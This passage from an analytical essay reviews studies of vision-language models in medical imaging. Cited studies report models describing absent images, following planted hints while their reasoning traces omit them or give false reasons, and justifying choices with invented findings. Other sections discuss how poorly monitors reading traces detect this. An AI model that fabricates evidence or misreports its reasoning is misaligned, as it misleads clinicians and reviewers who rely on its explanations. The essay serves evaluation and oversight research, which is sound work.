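Kayser and colleagues found that text encouraged people to accept errors, while Spitzer and colleagues found that a chain of thought made radiologists more accurate. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the radiologists' gain came from correct advice. When the advice was wrong, which is where Kayser and colleagues found their main evidence of harm, the chain of thought gave the radiologists no clear advantage over a single diagnosis.

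Expertise probably accounts for some of the remaining difference. A radiologist can think of other causes for a hazy patch, while a medical student may know only the one the AI has named. Song and colleagues' results support this, as does an experiment by Gaube and colleagues that Morton describes in *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*. In that experiment, AI annotations on chest X-rays significantly improved the accuracy of internal medicine and emergency physicians. Radiologists' accuracy improved only slightly, and the change could have been due to chance, but they became more confident.

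Expertise can't be the whole explanation, because experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were misled too. The chain of thought was also no less useful to specialists working on cases from their own field. Spitzer and colleagues found that it raised these specialists' accuracy by 13.0 points over no AI, compared with 7.9 points for a single diagnosis.

The source of the image description may matter as much. Kayser and colleagues' model wrote its sentences from the film, so a reader had to look at the film to check them. In Spitzer and colleagues' cases, the model also had a written description of the patient, and its diagnosis may have depended mostly on that. AuntMinnie's *LLMs outperform medical student in solving imaging cases* describes a study by Suh and colleagues on cases from the same journal series. The models tested were about equally accurate with and without the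 images, and less accurate when the text was shorter. If GPT-4 worked similarly, the radiologists could check much of its reasoning against the description on the screen. That would make the task more like the law school questions, where written rationales helped students a great deal.

Song and colleagues' two models also received different inputs. GPT-5 received radiologists' written descriptions of the images and got 76% of cases right. GPT-4o received the images and got 27% right. The gap can't be attributed to the inputs alone, because the models differed too. But a model given an expert's description doesn't have to recognize what is in the image, so its errors are more likely to be errors of interpretation, which a radiologist can spot by reading the rationale.

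In *The Expertise Paradox*, 12 readers described the main finding in each of 40 brain MRI cases, and GPT-4.1 suggested diagnoses based on their words. AuntMinnie reports that the model's accuracy closely followed the quality of those descriptions. Novices gained more from the suggestions than experts did, although experts described the findings better. A model that works from a reader's description is unlikely to correct an omission, such as a small pneumothorax the reader overlooked.

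Format could also explain why text did more harm in one experiment than the other. Kayser and colleagues used post-hoc explanations, which could be true even when the diagnosis was wrong, and they found the clearest harm from text in these misleading cases. Spitzer and colleagues' experiment with chain of thought had no such cases, because every wrong diagnosis came with an incorrect explanation. A flawed explanation gives an expert something to object to, but the radiologists did not reject these wrong diagnoses more often than wrong diagnoses with little or no explanation.

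The model's error rate matters too. GPT-4 was wrong on 20% of cases with the chain of thought, and the radiologists were less accurate than the model, so they could easily improve by accepting more of its correct answers. Doctors don't always do this. Sánchez cites a randomized trial of diagnostic reasoning in which physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In such a case, a rationale that persuades doctors to trust the model more could improve their diagnoses even if it makes them slightly worse at catching its errors.

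Song and colleagues' weaker model was wrong on 73% of cases. If its rationales were as persuasive as those in the invented example, raising acceptance by about 4 points for correct suggestions and 12 for wrong ones, accuracy would fall by about eight points.

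## How to test whether the text depends on the image

The models in Suh and colleagues' study were about equally accurate with and without the images. When such a model describes an image in its rationale, a reviewer can't treat the description as evidence, and the wording alone doesn't show whether the model used the image. To find out, the reviewer has to ask the same question again after changing the image or what the prompt leads the model to expect. Tests that edit the reasoning text measure faithfulness, which is a different property from dependence on the image.

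| Test | What a grounded model does | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the image | Points out that the image is missing | The model can write a convincing description with no image behind it |
| Swap in another patient's image | Keeps its answer if the finding is the same, and changes it if the finding differs | The answer does not follow the finding |
| Use an image that contradicts the usual case | Describes the unusual feature | The model falls back on what is usual |
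| State a false expectation in the prompt | Gives the same answer as before | The wording of a request can outweigh the image |

### Removing the image

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates. The researchers sent the questions to models with no image attached. Another model judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. If a reply did neither, the researchers counted it as a mirage, meaning a confident description of an image that doesn't exist. The leading models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

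When asked to interpret a missing chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote findings and an impression in the standard format, including "No visible pneumothorax". When asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and both added textbook details. Testers often tell models to rely on the visual evidence to improve accuracy, but this instruction raised most models' mirage rates to between 90% and 100%. In their ordinary chat interfaces, the models more often said the image was missing, unless the prompt mentioned an attachment.

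Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. The model often answered "normal", but more often it named a disease, including emergencies such as heart attacks. A report generator that denies pneumothorax by default has the opposite bias. The difference may come from the prompt, which asked for a "final diagnosis" and so implied there was something to diagnose. Because a language prior depends on the wording of the request, a hospital testing a model should use its own prompts.

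A mirage can still lead to the right answer. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six standard benchmarks without the images, and the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. They call this ratio the mirage score:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}$$

A model that is right 45% of the time without images and 60% with them has a mirage score of 0.75. But if each question has four options, guessing alone gives 25%. Subtracting that from both figures gives

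$$\frac{45-25}{60-25} \approx 0.57$$

The correction matters most for yes-or-no questions. A model that is right 70% of the time with images and guesses at random without them gets nothing from the text, yet its uncorrected mirage score is 0.71. The correction lowers that score to zero. One of the three medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, had only yes-or-no questions in this test, which may partly explain why medical benchmarks had some of the highest scores.

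Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them, but some of their own counts don't fit this. Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of 1,042 microscopy questions (32%) correctly without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of about 37 points. Its mirage score would be 0.47, or 0.25 after correcting for five answer options. The counts may come from a separate run, but they suggest that models differ more than the averages imply.

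The researchers trained a small text-only language model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, after removing the X-rays. On test questions that were not in its training data, the model outperformed the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The researchers judged its explanations comparable to the reference ones, and in some cases indistinguishable from them. A model can therefore score highly and produce a convincing description of an X-ray without receiving the image. The result doesn't show that a text model can diagnose patients, because the radiologists had not studied 100,000 of the benchmark's questions beforehand.

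Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 was less accurate under this instruction than when they left the image out and let it assume there was one. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of 30 academic subjects, assuming an image raised accuracy in 23 subjects and lowered it in five. They conclude that a model that assumes an image exploits hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when it knowingly guesses. Whatever the cause, asking for a guess underestimates how much a model can get from the text.

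One remedy, B-Clean, runs every model without images and deletes each question that at least one of them answers correctly. The models then answer the remaining questions with the images. With three models, this removed 74% to 77% of the questions from three benchmarks, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on the microscopy questions fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

Luck accounts for some of that. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, and B-Clean would delete all of those. B-Clean also keeps the questions whose text leads a model to the wrong answer, which helps explain how GPT-5.1 could score below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend B-Clean only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning.

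### What a missing image cannot show

A model that invents a description when it has no image may still use an image when it gets one, as Asadi and colleagues acknowledge. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-4-26B declined to answer any question about whether a finding was present when it had no X-ray, while Qwen3-VL-32B kept answering and reproduced 64% of its correct answers. Yet when the researchers swapped one X-ray for another, both models' answers partly followed the image.

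Accuracy without an image also depends on the model's default answer. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the multimodal systems that used images replied "No" whenever they answered a question about a finding. Their accuracy therefore equalled the share of those questions for which "No" was correct.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to training. They show that the best possible model that ignores the image does worse on the training objective only by the amount of information that the image adds once the question is known:

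$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text only}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, $A$ the answer, $V$ the image and $Q$ the question. The difference is small when the answer can be predicted from the question alone. Ordinary training data also contain no questions with a missing or mismatched image, so the model is not trained to decline to answer them.

Ahmed and colleagues added such examples to the training data, and the mirage rate on blank and wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. But one model, trained four times, also refused 3.5% to 25% of valid images, depending on the run. On a benchmark from outside the training data, mirages fell from 38% to 5%, while accuracy with the proper images stayed within one point of the original, so the model had learned when to decline but had not become better at reading images.

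More recent models handle a blank image well. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, replaced 183 medical images with plain grey ones and tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. None reported the finding, and all replied with a request for a better image. The prompt offered that reply as an option, which Phantom-0 did not, so this difference may partly explain the contrast with the older models.

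Poor images may be harder for models to handle than blank ones. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) tested the medical model MedGemma on images that gradually lost quality. At the noise level the paper treats as the breaking point, MedGemma still answered for 65% of the retinal photographs it had originally judged correctly, compared with 16% for blur. On skin images, it almost never abstained.

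### Swapping in another patient's image

Swapping the image tests how the model behaves when it still has a real film to read. Lotfinia and colleagues used 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. For questions about whether a finding was present, they replaced each film with one from another patient who had the same label for that finding, and then with one from a patient who had the opposite label.

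The table shows how many of each system's originally correct answers changed. The difference between the two swaps matters most, because a model might change its answer just because the picture is new. The published differences include only questions with answers under both swaps, so one of them doesn't exactly match the other columns.

| System | Changed after opposite-label swap (%) | Changed after same-label swap (%) | Difference (points) |
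|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0 | 13.6 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4 | 25.7 | 22.7 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5 | 23.9 | 29.6 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6 | 22.3 | 30.9 |
| Image-only classifier | 59.5 | 17.7 | 41.8 |

Every answer LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, gave was "Yes", whatever the film showed. Mistral-Small changed its answers about equally often whether or not the swap changed the finding, so its answers didn't depend on the finding. The other three language systems used the image, but when the finding changed, they kept about half of the answers that had been correct before.

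Some of those unchanged answers must come from misreading the new film rather than from the language prior. The image-only classifier receives no text, yet it also kept about 40% of its answers.

Accuracy would not have revealed these differences. A text-only version of MedGemma scored 55.3% on all the questions, higher than LLaVA-Med and Mistral-Small. It scored 91.8% on the questions where every finding was present, because it nearly always answered "Yes".

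Some of the questions asked whether a sentence from a report described the film, which is close to what someone checking a draft has to decide. Gemma-4 and Qwen3-VL were about 29 points more accurate than the text-only model, but mainly because they rejected more sentences of every kind, and most of the sentences contained a planted error. On balanced accuracy, which averages the scores on correct and incorrect sentences, neither was significantly better than the text-only model. This is a reason to be cautious about using one VLM to check another's report.

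Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. On 100 films, the three multimodal systems that used images changed between 20% and 28% of their correct answers. Two radiologists who read the same films changed 38% and 13% of theirs. A reader can often infer a finding from the rest of the film, so an unchanged answer after this kind of edit is weak evidence that a model's answer did not depend on the image.

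The systems were also less confident in correct answers that depended on the marked region than in those that did not. Qwen3-VL's average confidence was 82% for answers that depended on the region and 94% for those that did not. Internal confidence can help identify errors, as Steyvers and colleagues found, but it doesn't show which answers depend on the evidence in the image.

Consistent answers to reworded questions don't show that a model is using the image, because a model that relies on its prior will also be consistent. *PSF-Med* (2026) reports that MedGemma-27B seldom changed its answer when a question was reworded, but its answers also matched the ones it gave without the image 84% to 89% of the time.

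Adding text to the prompt can make a model's answer depend less on the image. *ModaLens* (2026) reports a test on 3,199 chest X-ray cases in which the image was swapped, usually for another from the same patient. MedGemma-27B changed its answer on 20.9% of trials when it had only the image and the question, but on 4.3% when it also had the radiology report. Relying on an accurate report is sensible, and many of the swaps would not have changed the right answer. Still, a hospital that includes earlier reports in its prompts should also include them when it runs the swap test.

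For findings text, a tester can compare reports sentence by sentence. The model drafts one report for a chest X-ray with a pneumothorax and another for a similar X-ray without one, and the tester checks whether the sentence about pneumothorax changes. If both drafts say there is no pneumothorax, the correct statement in the second draft is not evidence that the text depends on the image.

### Erasing only the finding

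Two patients' films differ in many ways, so an answer that changes after a swap may follow a chest tube or the position of the patient instead of the finding. Gurram and colleagues avoided this by using image-editing software to erase only the lesion and fill the gap with matching tissue. For comparison, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the same image and left the lesion alone. Their main measure is

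$$\text{gap} = P(\text{denied} \mid \text{lesion erased}) - P(\text{denied} \mid \text{edited elsewhere})$$

where "denied" means that the model answered "absent" or declined to decide. The gap is zero for a model that always gives the same answer, and for one that reacts only to signs of editing. It is 1 for a model that denies every erased lesion and no intact one.

The nine models that had recognized the grey images as useless did much worse here. They were right on 83% to 89% of the images that still had their lesions, but they reported a lesion on 41% to 62% of the 219 images that no longer had one. Gemini 4 did best, with a gap of 0.47, while GPT-6 Astra had a gap of 0.31.

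These figures somewhat overstate the problem. About half of the questions asked only whether there was an abnormality, and some images may have contained one besides the erased finding. When the question named the finding, the models still reported it on 38% to 54% of the images it had been erased from. Some of the edits also failed. A radiologist or a gastroenterologist checked 36 of them and thought the finding was still present in 16. On the other 20, the models reported the finding 43% of the time (95% interval 32% to 56%).

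Gurram and colleagues then trained a small model on such edited images. After training, it reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions and was still right on 85% of the images with lesions. But it did no better than before training on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, each pair showing the same patient with and without a polyp. Success on edited images may not carry over to unedited ones, so any hospital using this test should also include unedited pairs.

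### Images that contradict the usual case

In some naturally occurring images, the finding contradicts the prior. Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025), in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, collected 100 images of rare anatomy, such as extra fingers, kidneys fused into one, or a heart on the right side. They matched these with 100 typical images and asked simple questions, such as how many fingers are visible.

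On average, 25 models answered 71% of the questions correctly for typical anatomy and 28% for atypical anatomy. GPT-5, the best on atypical images, scored 80% and 44%. Three medical students scored 91% and 83%.

Most of the errors were answers that would be right for typical anatomy. When shown fused kidneys, the models counted two separate ones 96% of the time. GPT-5 gave the typical answer for 49% of the atypical images, compared with 12% for the students. Making the model larger hardly helped. In one family of models, increasing the size from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters raised accuracy on atypical images from 25.0% to 25.9%. Warning the models that the anatomy might be unusual raised accuracy by 4 to 14 points in seven of eight models and lowered it in the eighth.

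A model that writes "five" for a six-fingered hand may have detected the sixth finger and still given the wrong number, or it may have missed the finger and fallen back on the usual number. A reviewer could see the sixth finger in either case, but the two errors need different fixes. When Mayer and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to draw a box around each item it had to count, it drew the right number of boxes for 84% of typical images and 10% of atypical ones. This suggests that at least some errors arise before the model puts its answer into words.

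Newer models still make errors of this kind outside medicine. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) pairs pictures that contradict common sense with neutral questions, and includes wrong options based on what people would normally expect. GPT-5.5 scored between about 12 and 35, depending on the category, on its measure of how often models follow expectation instead of the picture. Models did worst on scientific and mathematical pictures.

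### Reversing the expectation in the prompt

Mayer and colleagues then kept the images the same and changed the prompt. They told three models that the image probably showed atypical anatomy, suggested an atypical answer, and asked for a different one only if there was direct visual evidence for it. The suggested answer was correct for atypical images and wrong for typical ones.

| Model | Atypical images, neutral prompt (%) | Atypical images, reversed prompt (%) | Typical images, neutral prompt (%) | Typical images, reversed prompt (%) |
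|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44 | 95 | 80 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 82 | 81 | 43 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 50 | 67 | 57 |

When the prompt included a hint, the accuracy gap between typical and atypical anatomy reversed for GPT-5 and Gemini. The gains on atypical images mean little, because the hint gave the right answer. The losses on typical images are more informative, because the hint was false and the image contained evidence against it. GPT-5 had been right about 80% of the typical images without the hint, and this fell to 42% with it.

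The instruction was strong, and people might also defer to it. Mayer and colleagues report no human results for this version. But doctors routinely state what they expect to find when they request a scan. A phrase such as "suspected pneumothorax" is much milder than this prompt, and a tester can measure its effect by submitting the same film with and without the phrase.

The answer options can also create an expectation. For 70 of the images, the researchers asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick to choose between two clinical decisions, such as a routine scan or a referral for genetic counselling. This time, the models did far better on atypical anatomy, with GPT-5 scoring 89%, compared with 23% on typical anatomy. The researchers attribute this to a preference for the more cautious option, which was right only when the anatomy was atypical. In several cases, the models justified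 that choice with invented findings, which a reviewer would see presented as visual evidence.

### Detecting a mirage when the image is present

All these tests measure how a model behaves over many cases, but a reviewer with one film and one draft needs to know whether the model used that film. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for a sign of this in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing the image and text.

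They first ran each question with and without the image. They labelled the response with the image "mirage-like" if the two responses gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said that it couldn't answer without the image. They left out unclear cases. To keep a detector from simply learning which topics produce mirages, they reworded each question four times and looked for pairs in which one wording led to a mirage-like response and the other did not.

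They then trained probes (simple classifiers) to predict the label from the activations. Guessing would be right half the time. Across three benchmarks, a linear probe was right 72% of the time for one model, Ovis2.5-2B, and 61% for a larger model from the Qwen3 family. A classifier that used only the words of the responses was right 65% and 52% of the time. The activations therefore seem to contain some information that the text does not, but too little for a reviewer to rely on. If one draft in five were mirage-like and a probe classified 72% of each kind correctly, only about 39% of the drafts it flagged would be mirage-like.

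Another probe used the difference between the activations with and without the image. It was right 92% of the time for Ovis and 77% for Qwen, and more than 95% of the time for both on VQA-RAD. The labels also came from comparing the two runs, which makes these results less impressive. Anyone who has run the model without the image could compare the two responses directly, without a probe.

A more serious problem is that the labels can count a response as mirage-like even when the model used the image. Suppose a model uses a normal film to rule out a pneumothorax and writes that there is none. If it writes the same sentence without the film, the method labels the response mirage-like. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are only a proxy, and that they have not shown that the signal they found causes mirages.

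One hypothesis is that mirages come in two forms. In one, the model answers from patterns in the text and ignores the image. In the other, it builds internal information about an image that isn't there and answers from that. If this is right, removing giveaway questions from training and test data would help with the first form but not the second. The evidence is indirect, since it rests mainly on probes working better on some benchmarks than on others.

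## How to test whether a chain of thought shows what produced the answer

Even when a vision-language model uses the image, its chain of thought may leave out what decided the answer. Suppose a doctor's request says "suspected pneumothorax", and the model reports a pneumothorax and cites a fine line at the top of the lung. The model may have based its answer on that line, or it may have based it on the request and mentioned a line because reports of a pneumothorax usually do.

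Researchers use two main tests. In a cue test, they add a cue for a particular answer to the prompt or image, then check whether the answer changes and whether the chain of thought gives the cue as the reason. In an edit test, they change one decisive detail in the reasoning and check whether the answer changes to match.

### Adding a cue

The cue test began with text-only models. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one always came in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% when it was the wrong choice. Their traces never mentioned the position. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, the prompt stated an answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged this hint about 25%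 of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

A model will sometimes choose the suggested answer anyway, so the tester also has to run the question without the cue. The effect of the cue is

$$P(\text{suggested answer} \mid \text{cue}) - P(\text{suggested answer} \mid \text{no cue})$$

If a model chooses B 10% of the time without the cue and 40% of the time with it, the cue raises the rate by 30 points. The cue may have had no influence on up to a quarter of the cued answers of B, so there would be none for those traces to mention.

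If the cue changes the answer but the trace doesn't mention it, the trace omits something that influenced the answer. Finding the cue in the trace proves less, because the rest of the trace may still be invented.

### Cues in the picture

In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) extended the test to images. They used 100 questions about which of two objects in a photograph was closer to the camera. They put some cues in the text, such as a written hint or asterisks around one option, and others in the picture, such as a printed hint or a thicker box around one object. They then examined the traces from questions where the answer followed the cue.

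Chains of thought from models trained by reinforcement learning to reason, such as Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, mentioned using cues far more often than those from other models, which hardly ever did. But even they mentioned using image cues less often than text cues, and they almost never mentioned the thickness of a box.

Similar omissions occurred with cues that nobody had planted. When the models sorted birds into water birds and land birds, their traces often gave the background as a reason for the answer. When they judged whether celebrities had blond hair, many traces mentioned the person's gender, but none gave it as a reason. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models disclose their use of a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. If so, a medical model would tend to leave out the shortcuts a reviewer would object to, such as a mark that one hospital puts on its films.

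Moll and colleagues applied the test to chest X-rays in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models Using Multimodal Perturbations* (2025). According to *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Gir Mahanta and colleagues, 2026), Moll's team added a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer or a box on the image. Text cues changed the explanations more than image cues did, and accurate answers did not reliably come with good explanations.

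### Admitting a cue and following it anyway

A model that names a cue may still follow it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) gave VLMs questions that the models had answered correctly without cues. They added marks to the image, a written suggestion or both, all pointing to the same wrong answer. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Task | Cues | Questions | Chose the suggested wrong answer | Did so without mentioning any cue |
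|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Colours of polygons | Image | 50 | 44 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Colours of polygons | Image and text | 50 | 49 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Recoloured photographs | Image | 68 | 19 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Recoloured photographs | Image and text | 68 | 57 | 49 or 50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Comparing pictures | Image and text | 22 | 19 | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Comparing pictures | Image and text | 21 | 19 | 4 |
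| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Colours of polygons | Image and text | 42 | 20 | 0 |

On the polygons, adding the written suggestion made Qwen2.5-VL mention cues far more often, but no less likely to follow them. The fall in silent errors is too large to be due to chance, but the rise in errors from 44 to 49 could be due to chance after correcting for multiple comparisons.

The admissions were also incomplete. Of the 49 traces that led to the suggested wrong answer when both cues were present, 35 mentioned only the text and eight mentioned the marks on the image. A reader would have learned about the text, which was easy to find in the prompt, and missed the marks.

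On 40 polygon questions, asking the model to give its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues removed all six silent errors, but the model still chose the suggested wrong answer 39 times, as before. When the model acknowledges a cue, a reviewer can at least object to it.

### Telling whether text or image decided the answer

Researchers who run a cue test know which cue to look for, but a reviewer usually doesn't. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) examined how much this matters. They used geometry problems that appeared entirely in the image, so the only relevant text in the prompt was a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed answer. Another model then read the traces. In one version, the researchers told it that there might have been a hint. In the other, they asked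 only whether the answer rested mainly on the text or the image.

With models trained to reason at length, the reader could often detect the hint's influence when it was looking for a hint, but otherwise it often mistook the same traces for genuine reasoning about the image. Simpler models wrote shorter traces and seldom mentioned the hint. The question about text and image worked better with them because their reasoning often didn't fit the picture or the answer.

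In one short trace, Qwen2.5-VL-7B calculated an angle of 55°, noted that this matched none of the options, and answered 90°, the value the hint had suggested. The trace never mentioned the hint. The reader looking for hints decided that the model had ignored it, while the reader asked about text and image noticed that the calculation didn't support the answer.

In a longer trace, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking worked out the correct length, $2\sqrt{3}$, and checked it. It then gave the professor's answer, 6, with the stated reason that the user had told it to follow the professor. The hint contained no such instruction, so the trace mentioned the cue but gave the wrong reason for following it.

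### Whether an unmentioned cue makes a trace unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, accept that models leave cues out of their traces but argue that such a trace can still describe real intermediate steps. They argue that a model's computation is spread over many parts at once, so any account in words has to leave things out. In the pneumothorax example, the request might have made the model give more weight to the top of the lung, where it then detected the line. A trace that mentions only the line would be incomplete, but the line would still have helped produce the answer.

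They tested this on text-only models, using traces that had failed the cue test. One method measures how much of the hint's effect passes through the trace:

$$\text{direct effect} = p(q_h, c) - p(q, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(q, c_h) - p(q, c)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer, $q$ is the question and $c$ is the trace. The subscript $h$ marks a question that includes the hint, or a trace written in response to such a question. To measure the indirect effect, we give the model the question without the hint, along with the trace written in response to the hinted question. If the hinted answer becomes more likely, the trace must be influencing the answer.

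When the hint came from a professor, its indirect effect through the trace was above zero for all three small models on all three question sets, even though the traces did not mention the professor. This is good evidence that the traces influenced the answers. It doesn't show that they described the models' reasons accurately, because an argument invented to fit the hinted answer would also make that answer more likely.

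Zaman and Srivastava also generated many traces for each question. With 16 attempts, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts hardly raised the chance that these models would mention hints hidden in metadata or formatting. A reviewer normally reads one trace, so a mention in another would be of little use.

The two sides differ partly over definitions. Barez and colleagues call a trace faithful only if it includes every causally important factor, so a trace that omits a decisive cue is unfaithful by definition. They don't require it to report every internal computation, and they accept that an incomplete trace can be useful. If faithfulness is instead a matter of degree, a trace that accurately reports some of what produced the answer but omits the rest can be partly faithful.

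Either way, to decide how much weight to give the line at the top of the lung, the reviewer needs to know whether the model would have reported it without the request. Running the model again without the request is a better way to find out than reading the trace more closely.

### Changing one detail in the reasoning

Bhowal and colleagues ran an edit test on two medical VLMs, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, with questions about X-ray, CT and MRI scans. Each model first answered and gave its reasoning. GPT-4o-mini then changed one clinical detail in that reasoning, such as the side of a finding, and stated which answer the new text implied. The researchers counted how often each model switched to that answer.

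A model might adopt the changed detail only because it follows whatever text it is given. To distinguish this from dependence on its own reasoning, the researchers supplied the same edit in two ways. In one, they labelled it as evidence and told the model to trust it. In the other, they put it where the model's reasoning would normally be and let the model write only the answer.

| How often the answer followed the edit (%) | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
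|---|---|---|
| Edit supplied as outside evidence | 33.3 | 55.9 |
| Edit in place of the model's own reasoning | 73.5 | 61.6 |
| The same, for edits to whether a finding was present | 86.0 | 74.3 |
| The same, for edits to left or right | 17.2 | 47.4 |

Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning altered at most 3.3% of answers, so the models were responding to the clinical details. When the researchers supplied the edit as evidence but dropped the instruction to trust it, about a sixth of MedGemma's changed answers disappeared, so deference explained part of its behaviour. LLaVA-Med showed no such effect. It adopted the edited text only 16.0% of the time when the prompt called that text the model's "own earlier finding", far less often than when the text replaced its reasoning. Telling a model that it wrote a text is therefore a poor substitute for replacing its reasoning with that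 text.

The test by Bhowal and colleagues does not fully support their conclusion that an auditor who reads such reasoning is reading what produced the answer. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged 11 words and can amount to the answer itself. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, reversing "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image" gives the model a new answer to copy.

Supplying reasoning to a model can change its response mostly because the reasoning contains an answer. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues. The model was right 30 times when given reasoning it had written without the cues, 38 times when given only its earlier answer, and once when given the reasoning with the answer removed. The edited reasoning was mostly generic, so this doesn't prove that detailed visual reasoning is useless. But an edit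 test needs a version with only the answer to show whether the reasoning adds anything.

An edit test also starts after the model has written its reasoning, so it can't show where the reasoning came from. In Lotfinia and colleagues' experiment, a LLaVA-Med model answered "Yes" whatever the film showed. A model could write a stock sentence without using the image, answer in line with it, and still pass the edit test.

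*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a complementary test that changes the visual evidence an explanation cites. The answer may stay the same if other evidence still supports it, but the explanation should stop citing what is no longer there. All the models tested showed substantial gaps in faithfulness.

### Whether the model needed the reasoning

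Another defence of chains of thought, which Barez and colleagues discuss, is that a model needs the written steps to solve a hard problem, so those steps must help produce the answer. Some of Sánchez Villegas and colleagues' results support this. On 436 geometry problems with the full question in the text, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking was right 29% of the time before it wrote any reasoning and 70% afterwards.

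By contrast, the same model without this reasoning training already favoured its final answer before it began to reason, and never switched, in at least half of the cases it got right. A trace written in those cases is close to a post-hoc explanation. The reasoning-trained version typically settled on a correct answer after six steps, but on a wrong one after one. Much of a long trace can therefore elaborate on an early mistake.

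Writing out reasoning steps often seems to make models less accurate on questions about medical images. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with chains of thought for seven models on five medical benchmarks. Chain of thought was less accurate in 34 of the 35 comparisons. The average loss ranged from 1.4 points for Grok-4-Fast to 14.3 for the medical model Hulu-Med, and Gemini 3 Flash lost about five.

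Wu and colleagues think the problem starts when the model describes the image. If it describes a faint finding wrongly, the later steps build on that mistake. To test this, they gave four models a box around the relevant region and a description written by a stronger model.

| Model | Direct answer (%) | Chain of thought (%) | Direct answer with box and description (%) | Chain of thought with box and description (%) |
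|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.9 | 66.2 | 84.4 | 84.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 74.0 | 68.7 | 85.1 | 85.3 |
| Lingshu-7B | 82.0 | 75.8 | 85.6 | 85.8 |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 87.4 | 63.2 | 88.5 | 77.9 |

The help improved chain of thought more than it improved direct answers, which supports the researchers' explanation. But even with the help, chain of thought only matched direct answers in three models and remained much worse in the fourth. Some of the descriptions may also have revealed the answer. The prompts could account for part of the original gap, because only the direct-answer prompt asked for a single word or phrase, which suits benchmarks with short reference answers.

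Removing the image also reduced accuracy more with chain of thought than with direct answering, so the traces had some connection to the image. Still, if a model can answer a question better without writing any steps, the question's difficulty is no reason to think the steps produced the answer.

### What a reviewer can infer from a trace

A coherent trace is weak evidence that the image decided the answer, partly because developers train some medical models on explanations written to fit known answers. *OpenMedReason* (2026) gave a model the image, the question and the correct answer, and told it to explain why that answer was correct. *Fundus-R1* (2026), which describes a model for photographs of the back of the eye, also worked backwards from known answers to generate 146,425 traces. It discarded almost half after an automatic check and acknowledges that working backwards inevitably produces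 errors. A model trained on such text can learn what a good justification sounds like without learning to use the evidence it cites.

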